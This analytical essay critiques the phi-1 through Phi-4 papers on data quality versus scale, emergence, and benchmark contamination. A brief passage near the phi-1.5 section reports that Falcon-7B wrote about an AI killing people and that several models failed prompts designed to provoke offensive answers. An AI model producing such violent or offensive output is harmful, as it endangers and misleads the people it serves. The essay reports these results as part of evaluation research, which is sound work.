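The filter is the cleanest evidence that data quality matters. The model trained on unfiltered code stopped improving after about 200 billion tokens, while the one trained on filtered code did better with fewer than half as many training steps. Despite the paper's title, adding the textbooks helped the model solve only four more problems, which could easily be luck on a test of this size. Most of the gain came from the exercises. The small model trained on them scored 16 points higher than the larger model did without them.

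That is less surprising than it sounds, because HumanEval tests exactly the skills that the exercises train. Whether some exercises were too similar to the test problems became a separate dispute.

Phi-1 also did well against other companies' models. StarCoder, with 15.5 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training data, scored 33.6%, or 40.8% with a special prompt. Training compute grows roughly with parameters times tokens, and by that measure StarCoder used about 240 times as much as phi-1. WizardCoder (57.3%) and GPT-4 (67%) scored higher than phi-1. GPT-3.5, which generated the exercises for phi-1, scored 47%, slightly below phi-1.

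Better data raised the score at both model sizes, but two sizes are too few to show that the shape of the scaling law changed.

### Quality instead of scale?

The paper's comparison with StarCoder leaves out the cost of training GPT-3.5, which its own table lists at 175 billion parameters, and the cost of training GPT-4. It is therefore unclear in what sense quality replaced scale.

The claim holds up fairly well for the filter. People could have rated the 100,000 code samples, and Gunasekar and colleagues say they used GPT-4 merely to avoid tedious work, so the gain from 12% to 18% doesn't depend on a giant model, at least in principle. The claim is harder to support for the exercises, because writing 880,000 of them by hand, at ten minutes each, would take one person more than seventy working years. In practice, the largest gain, which came from these exercises, depended on a very large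 model that could already program.

Phi-1 does show that the results of large-scale training can be reused. Once someone has trained GPT-3.5, others can use its output to build a model that is cheap to train and run, and that slightly beats it on one narrow test. This is valuable, but it is not evidence that anyone could have reached GPT-3.5's level of programming without large-scale training first.

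### Two meanings of emergence

The standard definition of emergence comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). An ability is emergent if larger models have it and smaller models don't, which also implies that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, give the example of adding three-digit numbers. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

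Gunasekar and colleagues use "emergence" for abilities that appear with greater size when they compare phi-1 with phi-1-small. They also use it for abilities that phi-1 has and phi-1-base lacks, although those two models are the same size and differ only in the fine-tuning. The paper therefore needs separate evidence for emergence from size and emergence from fine-tuning.

Both rest largely on worked examples like those in "Sparks". One uses PyGame, a library for simple games that appears in none of the exercises. The task in the prompt is to program a ball that moves by a random amount at every step, stays inside a 400-by-600 area, and jumps to a given point when the user presses the space bar.

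- Phi-1 wrote a correct main loop. It drew a new random step each time, kept the ball inside the limits and dealt with the space bar.
- Phi-1-base got the space bar right but gave the ball a velocity instead of random steps.
- Phi-1-small picked a random step once and then kept repeating it. It ignored the space bar, and in place of a ball it drew a white rectangle.

The authors conclude that phi-1-small understood the logic but lacked the capacity to learn the right function calls. This overstates the model's understanding, because its logic was also wrong.

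In another example, the models were asked how to increase a plot's resolution and rotate it. Phi-1-base replied with one sentence, while phi-1 gave a numbered answer with sample code. *Textbooks Are All You Need* counts this as better chat ability, but the example is weaker than the paper suggests. Fine-tuning improved the form of the answer more than its content, since the two commands that should make these changes, `ax.set_dpi` and `ax.rotate`, do not exist in the plotting library and the program would crash.

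"Textbooks Are All You Need" doesn't report how many other examples its authors tried, but it describes failures, including trouble with long prompts, counting and the layout of objects on a screen.

### Did fine-tuning reorganize what the model knew?

The phi-1 team suggests that fine-tuning may have helped the model reorganize and consolidate knowledge from pretraining. The PyGame example fits a simpler explanation just as well, in which pretraining supplied the PyGame commands and the exercises taught the model to carry out a description point by point, as the team designed them to do. The team would have had to look inside the model to show that anything was reorganized.

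They could also have checked how much help phi-1-base needed. Phi-1 itself failed to build a four-layer neural network from one prompt but tended to succeed when they put the line `import torch` at the top. So a failure on one prompt does not show that an ability is missing. Placing a few solved problems before the PyGame request might have led phi-1-base to a good answer too, and would have taken almost no effort to try.

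Other researchers have studied the general idea that pretraining teaches a model most of what it knows and later training only brings it out. It goes by the name of the superficial alignment hypothesis. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, made it measurable by asking how much information one must add to a model to get a given performance. For a model with parameters $\theta$, a task $T$ and a target score $\delta$, they define

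$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\, \mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta \,\},$$

the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target with the model's help. Nobody can compute this exactly, but any program that works gives an upper limit. They tested mathematics, translation and following instructions, on models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Pretraining put strong performance within reach, but getting there could take programs of megabytes or even gigabytes. After post-training, far shorter ones were enough.

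This supports something like the phi-1 paper's explanation that the ability is already there but hard to get at, though phi-1 is not a clean case. The study that named the hypothesis used 1,000 examples for fine-tuning, while phi-1 used 880,000, or hundreds of megabytes of text, which is enough to teach a model a good deal that it didn't know. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), other work has found that the benefits of post-training keep growing with the amount of data, which one wouldn't expect if post-training only brought out existing knowledge.

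Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a connection between the two meanings of emergence. They took checkpoints, copies saved during training, of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and ranked them by pretraining loss $L$, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On school mathematics and multiple-choice questions, accuracy stayed near chance until the loss fell below some value $E$, and then rose:

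$$\text{accuracy} = A \cdot \max(E - L,\, 0) + B$$

Fine-tuning on the task raised $E$, so weaker models could do it, and more fine-tuning data raised $E$ further. Snell and colleagues could sometimes use this pattern to predict when an ability would appear without fine-tuning in models trained with up to four times as much computation. The exercises may therefore have given phi-1 abilities that would otherwise have appeared only in a larger model. But Snell and colleagues fine-tuned models on the same tasks they tested, whereas phi-1 was not fine-tuned on PyGame.

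### Does size matter?

Gunasekar and colleagues say that comparing phi-1 with phi-1-small confirms that the number of parameters plays a key role in emergence, but two sizes are too few to distinguish a sudden jump from a steady climb. Phi-1 has nearly four times as many parameters as phi-1-small, and it scored under six points higher on HumanEval. Changing the starting weights made about as much difference. According to Javaheripi's talk, a version of phi-1 with the same size and data, but trained from copies of phi-1-small's weights, scored 55.5%, about five points more than the original.

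*Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering* (O'Brien, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues, 2024) tested CodeGen models at four sizes, from 350 million to 16.1 billion parameters, and found no evidence of emergence in tasks such as fixing bugs. I would not put much weight on that result.

They fit a straight line to the four scores and report emergence only if the scores differ from the line by more than 10 points on average. With these four model sizes, a jump from 0% at the three smaller sizes to 80% at the largest would still have counted as steady growth.

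### The mirage objection

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many sudden jumps come from the scoring. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability $p$, and an answer counts only if all $L$ of its tokens are right. If errors are independent, then

$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^L, \qquad \text{expected wrong tokens} \approx L(1-p).$$

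As the per-token accuracy $p$ improves steadily, the number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but accuracy on long answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. For 50-token answers, raising $p$ from 90% to 95% increases answer accuracy from 0.5% to 8%, and raising it to 99% increases answer accuracy to 61%.

They tested this on GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. The jumps disappeared when they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, and with more test questions even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, over 92% of the abilities that others had labeled emergent appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image models, where nobody had reported any, just by choosing a strict enough scoring rule. They don't deny that real emergence can occur.

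HumanEval is an all-or-nothing test, so the objection applies to phi-1. If a solution were 50 tokens long and every token had to be right, the score would rise from 29% to 50.6% if $p$, the chance of getting each token right, rose from only about 97.6% to 98.6%. Gunasekar and colleagues were aware of the problem and had GPT-4 grade solutions to 50 new problems, giving partial credit. Phi-1-base scored 37% and phi-1 52%, a smaller gap than on HumanEval, though the problems were also different.

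Partial credit can also mislead. Berti and colleagues point out that a model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 has only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. Similarly, programmers want code that runs, so the jump from mostly broken to mostly working programs matters even if its cause is gradual.

Some jumps remain even under gentler scoring. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), researchers measured the probability that models gave to the correct option in multiple-choice tests and still found a tipping point. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all.

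Berti and colleagues review a result that is directly relevant to phi-1's recipe. Gu and others (2025) mixed made-up biographies, dense with facts, into ordinary web text. Below a certain share of biographies, a model memorized almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Above that share, memorization rose sharply, and the loss changed just as sharply. If code behaves similarly, filtering may help a small model partly because the model learns almost nothing from good examples when poor ones far outnumber them.

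The case for unpredictability, the other half of the standard definition, has also weakened. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) gave models part of the solution to each problem, or mixed in predictions from a stronger model. Small models that scored near zero unaided then improved smoothly as the hints grew. The team forecast a large model's unaided score on school mathematics to within 3 points of the actual 25.9%, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models predicted a score 13 points too low.

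In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) raise a different problem, the role of luck in training. They trained hundreds of small models on addition, changing only the random seed among models of the same size. The seed sets the starting weights and the order of the data. At many sizes, the models split into those that could add longer numbers than they had trained on and those that couldn't. The chance of success rose gradually with size, but anyone who trained only one model per size could see a sudden jump in ability, or none, depending on the seeds.

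They found a similar split when they reset the last layers of a model with 500 million parameters and retrained it 80 times on news and multiple-choice questions. The split remained when they used a continuous score. But many of the successful models did little better than guessing, so the sudden improvement was mostly in answering in the right format.

Gunasekar and colleagues report one main run each for phi-1 and phi-1-small. Pretraining phi-1 took less than four days on eight processors, so Microsoft could have afforded ten runs at each of several sizes. Those runs would have shown how much of the difference between the two models was due to size.

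## Later Phi models and the dispute over contamination

Phi-1 did little besides write short Python programs, which left open whether better data could make up for a model's small size on broader tasks. Its successors covered common sense, school mathematics and general knowledge. Lee co-wrote the reports on phi-1.5, Phi-2, Phi-3 and Phi-4. The phi-1.5 report has six authors, and the Phi-3 report has more than a hundred. The models performed very well for their size, and critics suspected contamination, meaning that test questions or close variants of them had got into the training data.

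### Growth along the Phi line

In *Textbooks Are All You Need II*, Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) introduced phi-1.5, which kept phi-1's design and its 1.3 billion parameters. They expanded phi-1's training text with about 20 billion tokens of synthetic, textbook-like writing on science, daily life and other people's thoughts and feelings, spread over 20,000 topics. Phi-1.5 did about as well on common-sense tests as models five times larger.

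Phi-2 followed with 2.7 billion parameters. According to Microsoft's *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024), it matched models trained on ordinary text that were 25 times larger. The Phi-3 models trained first on filtered web pages and then on a stricter selection mixed with synthetic text. The smallest, phi-3-mini, came close to GPT-3.5 on average and ran on an iPhone 14. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes Phi-4's training mix as 40% synthetic text, 15% rewritten web pages, 15% filtered web pages, 20% code, and 10% books, academic papers and similar material.

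In the table, computation is parameters times tokens, scaled so that phi-1 equals 1. The Phi-3 report gives no token count for Phi-2. MMLU is a large multiple-choice exam in school and professional subjects, and the testing method varied between reports.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens seen in training | Computation | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1 | 1.3 billion | 50 billion | 1 | – |
| phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 150 billion | 3 | 37.6 |
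| Phi-2 | 2.7 billion | – | – | 56.3 |
| phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 190 | 68.8 |
| phi-3-small | 7 billion | 4.8 trillion | 520 | 75.7 |
| phi-3-medium | 14 billion | 4.8 trillion | 1,030 | 78.0 |
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 10 trillion | 2,150 | 84.8 |

In the eighteen months between Phi-1 and Phi-4, the number of parameters grew elevenfold and the number of training tokens two-hundredfold. Phi-1 used far less computation than StarCoder, a larger competing model, but Phi-4 used about nine times as much as StarCoder. This growth suggests that data quality could not simply replace scale.

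Other companies' models were growing too, so a contemporary model is a fairer comparison for Phi-4. Phi-4 beat Qwen 2.5, a Chinese model of the same size, on nine of twelve benchmarks. It scored 56.1% to Qwen's 42.9% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, though it was much worse at following precise instructions. The number of parameters can't explain those wins, and better data probably explains a good part of them. But showing that better data improves a model of a given size is a more modest result than showing that it can substitute for size.

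Size still mattered in the Phi-3 models when the data was good. Phi-3-mini and the larger phi-3-medium trained on the same text, though phi-3-medium made slightly more passes over it. Phi-3-medium averaged 76.7 over twenty benchmarks, compared with 69.7 for phi-3-mini.

The Phi-3 team also found that the right training data depends on the size of the model. They removed facts such as the result of a particular day's Premier League match, which might be useful to a very large model but would take up capacity that a small one needs for reasoning. Some scores improved much less from 7 to 14 billion parameters than from 3.8 to 7 billion, and the team suspected that its data mix did not suit the largest model.

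This choice left the models weaker on factual knowledge, where data quality made up for small size much less than it did in reasoning. Phi-3-medium beat GPT-3.5 on school arithmetic by 91.0% to 78.1%, but lost to it on TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge, by 73.9% to 85.8%. The Phi-3 report acknowledges that a small model lacks the capacity to store many facts and suggests giving it a search engine.

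### Phi-1.5 with and without web text

Li, Bubeck and colleagues trained two more versions of phi-1.5 to find out what web text added. They trained one only on filtered web text and code, and the other on a mixture of web and synthetic text. All three models have 1.3 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | Web only (%) | Almost all synthetic (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 32.9 | 44.4 | 44.9 |
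| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 47.8 | 47.6 | 48.4 |
| GSM8k (school arithmetic) | under 3 | 40.2 | 44.6 |
| HumanEval (Python) | 17.2 | 34.1 | 41.4 |

Filtering alone helped a little. The web-only Phi model, trained on a filtered 15% of a web collection, scored 32.9% on ARC-Challenge, while Falcon-RW, a model of the same size trained on the full collection, scored 28.2%. Adding synthetic text helped much more on some tests but made no difference on HellaSwag, which Lee and his coauthors think depends more on memorized knowledge.

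The mixed model's seven-point lead on HumanEval in the last column may come from longer training rather than from using both kinds of text, since it trained on 300 billion tokens and phi-1.5 on 150 billion. Li, Bubeck and colleagues describe phi-1.5's coding ability as quite close to phi-1's, which is generous, since phi-1 had scored 50.6%.

Training on synthetic text affected what the model wrote as well as its test scores. The researchers gave several models an unfinished sentence about what an AI would do first after becoming self-aware. Falcon-7B, trained on web text, wrote about killing people, while phi-1.5 wrote about trying to understand the motives behind its instructions. On 86 prompts written to provoke offensive answers, they judged that phi-1.5 failed 34, which is still a high rate but lower than that of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which failed 54.

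The arithmetic result is the hardest to interpret. The jump from under 3% to 40% could mean that models learn reasoning far better from textbook-like writing than from web text, or that the synthetic text contained problems very similar to those in the test.

### Three kinds of contamination

The simplest kind of contamination is copying, when a test question appears word for word in the training text, often because someone has posted the test online. Developers look for it by searching for long runs of words that appear in both the test and the training text.

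Rewording is harder to catch. Abdin and colleagues give an example from a public collection of math problems. When a new man weighing 71 kg replaces an oarsman weighing 53 kg, the average weight in the boat rises by 1.8 kg, and the problem asks how many oarsmen there are. A question in the benchmark AGIEval gives the number of oarsmen as ten and asks for the weight of the new man. Both depend on the same equation:

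$$\frac{71 - 53}{10} = 1.8$$

A model that had memorized the first problem would have seen every number it needed for the second. Microsoft's filter caught this pair because the two texts share thirteen consecutive words, but it could easily have missed a version about passengers in an elevator.

A model can also be trained on the test task, meaning that its training text contains no test questions but drills the same skill in the same format. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025) distinguishes this from leakage and does not treat it as malpractice, but argues that it distorts comparisons between models and claims about emergence. Phi-1's exercises are a clear example because they set the same task as HumanEval.

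### Phi-1's own checks

Gunasekar and colleagues searched for runs of 13 words that the phi-1 exercises shared with HumanEval. They found matches for four questions, all false positives. In one case, two unrelated problems both happened to define the frequency of an integer.

To catch rewording, they compared the programs themselves. They measured the distance between CodeGen's numerical summaries of two programs, which tends to be small if the programs do similar things. They also counted the edits needed to turn one program's syntax tree, a diagram of its structure that ignores names and comments, into the other's. They then removed the exercises too similar to a HumanEval problem, repeated the fine-tuning on the rest, and compared the result with StarCoder. They did this at four levels of strictness, removing between 42,500 and 354,000 of the 879,500 exercises.

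The table gives the number of problems solved at the lightest and heaviest levels. A problem is "similar" if it has at least one close match among the original exercises, and a stricter filter counts more problems as similar.

| Exercises removed | HumanEval problems | phi-1 | phi-1 retrained | StarCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42,500 | 71 similar | 58 | 53 | 41 |
| 42,500 | 93 others | 25 | 30 | 27 |
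| 354,000 | 116 similar | 69 | 61 | 53 |
| 354,000 | 48 others | 14 | 13 | 15 |

Copying and close rewording are unlikely to explain most of phi-1's score, because the model still solved 74 problems when fine-tuned without 40% of the exercises, including those most like the test. It solved 83 after fine-tuning on the full set and 48 before fine-tuning.

The evidence that phi-1 is better than StarCoder is much weaker. Gunasekar and colleagues write that the retrained model wins "by a large margin" even after heavy pruning, but it solved 74 problems to StarCoder's 68, or 45.1% to 41.5%. If one treats the two results as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 5.5 points, so the lead could easily be chance. On the 48 problems least like the exercises, StarCoder led by 31.2% to 27.1%, which could just as easily be chance. At the three lighter levels of pruning, the retrained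 model solved two or three more of the dissimilar problems than StarCoder did.

Phi-1's original lead over StarCoder came entirely from problems that resembled its exercises. It solved 15 more problems overall, but two fewer among the 93 with no very close match in the exercises. StarCoder also did better on the similar problems, so they are probably easier, but the gap between the two groups was far larger for phi-1.

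Pruning can't rule out an effect of training on the test task, because the 525,500 remaining exercises still have HumanEval's format. It also doesn't show whether the retrained model lost nine problems because the removed exercises resembled HumanEval or because it trained on fewer exercises. Removing 354,000 exercises at random and retraining would have helped to separate these explanations.

The other check used the 50 new problems, written by people who had seen neither the exercises nor the final model. A typical problem is to write a function that sorts two lists, joins them, squares every second number, drops the small numbers and removes duplicates. GPT-4 graded the solutions without running the programs. StarCoder scored 51%, just below phi-1's 52%.

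Gunasekar and colleagues' figures do not support two of their claims about the new problems. They call phi-1's score significantly higher than StarCoder's, but the gap fell from 17 points on HumanEval to one point on the new problems, which is too small to be meaningful with only 50 problems. They also say that the new problems rank the models as HumanEval does, but phi-1-small beat StarCoder on HumanEval by 45% to 34% and lost to it on the new problems by 45% to 51%.

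The checks do support the claim that phi-1 roughly matched StarCoder on unfamiliar problems. That is still a very good result for a model with a twelfth of StarCoder's parameters and far less training.

### A parody and a fresh test

In September 2023, the month of the phi-1.5 report, Rylan Schaeffer published a parody titled *Pretraining on the Test Set Is All You Need*. It described phi-CTNL (pronounced "fictional"), a model with one million parameters that scored 100% on MMLU, GSM8k, HumanEval and other benchmarks. Schaeffer (2023) credited the quality of the training data, which consisted entirely of the benchmarks. He had also led the paper that called many emergent abilities a mirage.

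Schaeffer's website labels the paper as satire, and a joke about a made-up model isn't evidence of how Microsoft trained its real ones. But the joke makes the logical point that a very small model trained on the test would also be expected to get a surprisingly high score, so the score alone can't show that the data was good.

In a later, serious study of the problem, *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues mixed web text with different numbers of copies of MATH, a benchmark of contest problems, and pretrained models of several sizes on the mixtures. This design isolates the effect of exact copies of test problems, but not of reworded problems or of training on the test task.

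*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) is the best source of evidence about Phi itself. The team, at the data company Scale AI, started from GSM8k, the arithmetic benchmark on which phi-1.5 had done so well. One GSM8k problem is to work out how many pages James writes in a year if he sends a three-page letter to two friends twice a week. Annotators wrote 1,205 new problems in the same style, without help from any language model, to make a new test called GSM1k, which the team initially kept private.

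A new test is a fair comparison with GSM8k only if the two are equally hard. People asked to pick the one new problem out of a set of five were right 22% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Fourteen other people solved an average of 4.4 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 old ones. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which predate any likely leak of GSM8k, also each scored about the same on both tests.

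Almost every version and size of the Phi and Mistral models scored lower on the new test. Phi-2 dropped 6 points. With this many questions, the standard error of its score is about 1.4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. GPT, Gemini and Claude models showed little or no drop.

Phi-2 still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a Llama 2 model with over 25 times as many parameters. The GSM1k results therefore show that Phi-2's published arithmetic score was somewhat inflated, but they support Microsoft's claim about how it compared with larger models, at least for this Llama 2 model and for arithmetic.

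Zhang and colleagues then asked whether leaked questions had caused the gaps. For each model, they calculated the average log-probability it gave to GSM8k's test questions,

$$\frac{1}{c} \sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}),$$

where $x_i$ are the tokens of a question and $c$ is its length in characters. Models usually give higher probabilities to text they have trained on. Those with larger gaps did tend to have higher values, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd, a math model with one of the largest gaps, had a fairly low value.

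The paper concludes that leaks are probably only part of the explanation. Developers may also collect training data that resembles a benchmark, or use benchmark scores to choose which saved copy, or checkpoint, of a model to release. The phi-1 team certainly did the first. They also kept the best of six checkpoints from fine-tuning, but didn't say how they chose it.

### The reply in the Phi-4 report

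Abdin and colleagues say they improved their filtering for Phi-4. The new filter compares training text with 20 benchmarks and rejects any text that shares an unusual 13-word sequence, or enough seven-word sequences, with a test question. They acknowledge that the filter can miss rephrased questions.

They therefore also tested the model on questions written after they had collected the training text. These were the 78 different questions in the November 2024 papers of the AMC-10 and AMC-12, which are American school mathematics contests. A correct answer earned 6 points and a blank answer earned 1.5. According to Maginative's *Phi-4*, the model averaged 91.8 points out of 150, ahead of 89.8 for Google's Gemini Pro 1.5.

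The Phi-4 team discloses that it had seen the scores of two other candidate models before choosing the final one. This hardly matters, since all three scored above 89.

Phi-4's result on new contest problems is strong evidence that neither copied nor reworded test questions explain its ability in mathematics. Phi-4 had practiced extensively, because its developers had collected tens of millions of problems and solutions. That is a weak objection here, since a student who solves new contest problems after practicing on old ones has learned contest mathematics. The result is not evidence about phi-1 or Phi-2, which had different training data.

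On PhiBench, the team's private test, Phi-4 scored 56.2 and GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that served as its teacher, scored 72.4. Phi-4 had beaten GPT-4o by between 5 and 6 points on the public benchmarks MATH and GPQA. PhiBench's questions are original, but they also cover a wider range of skills, such as debugging code and finding errors in proofs, and the reversal may reflect that range rather than contamination. However, the team used PhiBench to guide Phi-4's development, which should have helped Phi-4 if anything.

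### Synthetic text against web text

The Phi-4 report also compares synthetic and web text more directly than the earlier Phi papers did. In one experiment, the researchers took partly trained models and trained them further on the same number of tokens. Some models went through a fixed set of synthetic text 4 times and spent the rest of their tokens on fresh web pages. Others went through the synthetic text 12 times and saw fewer web pages. The second group did better on MMLU, so on that test, repeating good synthetic text helped more than adding new web text.

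In another experiment, they trained two 13-billion-parameter models without ordinary web text. The figures show each model's difference in points from phi-3-medium, which was trained on both web and synthetic text.

| Training text | HumanEval | MATH | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only | +12.1 | +4.9 | +0.8 | −14.8 |
| Half synthetic, half rewritten web pages | +13.3 | +8.1 | +0.3 | −7.7 |

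The comparison is imperfect because the synthetic text included sources that phi-3-medium had not been trained on, but the pattern matches the earlier results. Synthetic text helped with programming and mathematics but seriously harmed factual knowledge, and the models trained only on it also hallucinated more. Rewriting web pages recovered about half of the lost knowledge.

Abdin and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the gains in reasoning. A person who has already worked out a solution may write the answer first, so a model learning to predict the next token has to predict the answer before seeing any of the steps. When a model writes the solution, each token follows from the ones before it, which makes the reasoning easier to learn.

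They also tried different mixes in smaller runs of a trillion tokens. Giving the entire share being tested to synthetic text raised the average score by 0.8 points over the final mix, a difference too small to mean much. Splitting that share between synthetic and web text left the average unchanged but raised the TriviaQA score by 6.9 points. They describe these runs as hand-picked. They included web text in the final mix mainly to improve factual knowledge.

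Phi-4's synthetic text depended on human writing. The team started much of it from passages in web pages, books and code, and found that small errors in those passages could badly damage the text generated from them. Questions written by people were also substantially more effective for training than synthetic ones. For the later Phi-4-Mini, Microsoft reused Phi-4's synthetic text and improved its filters. *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) describes the resulting collection of 5 trillion tokens as better and larger than the previous one.
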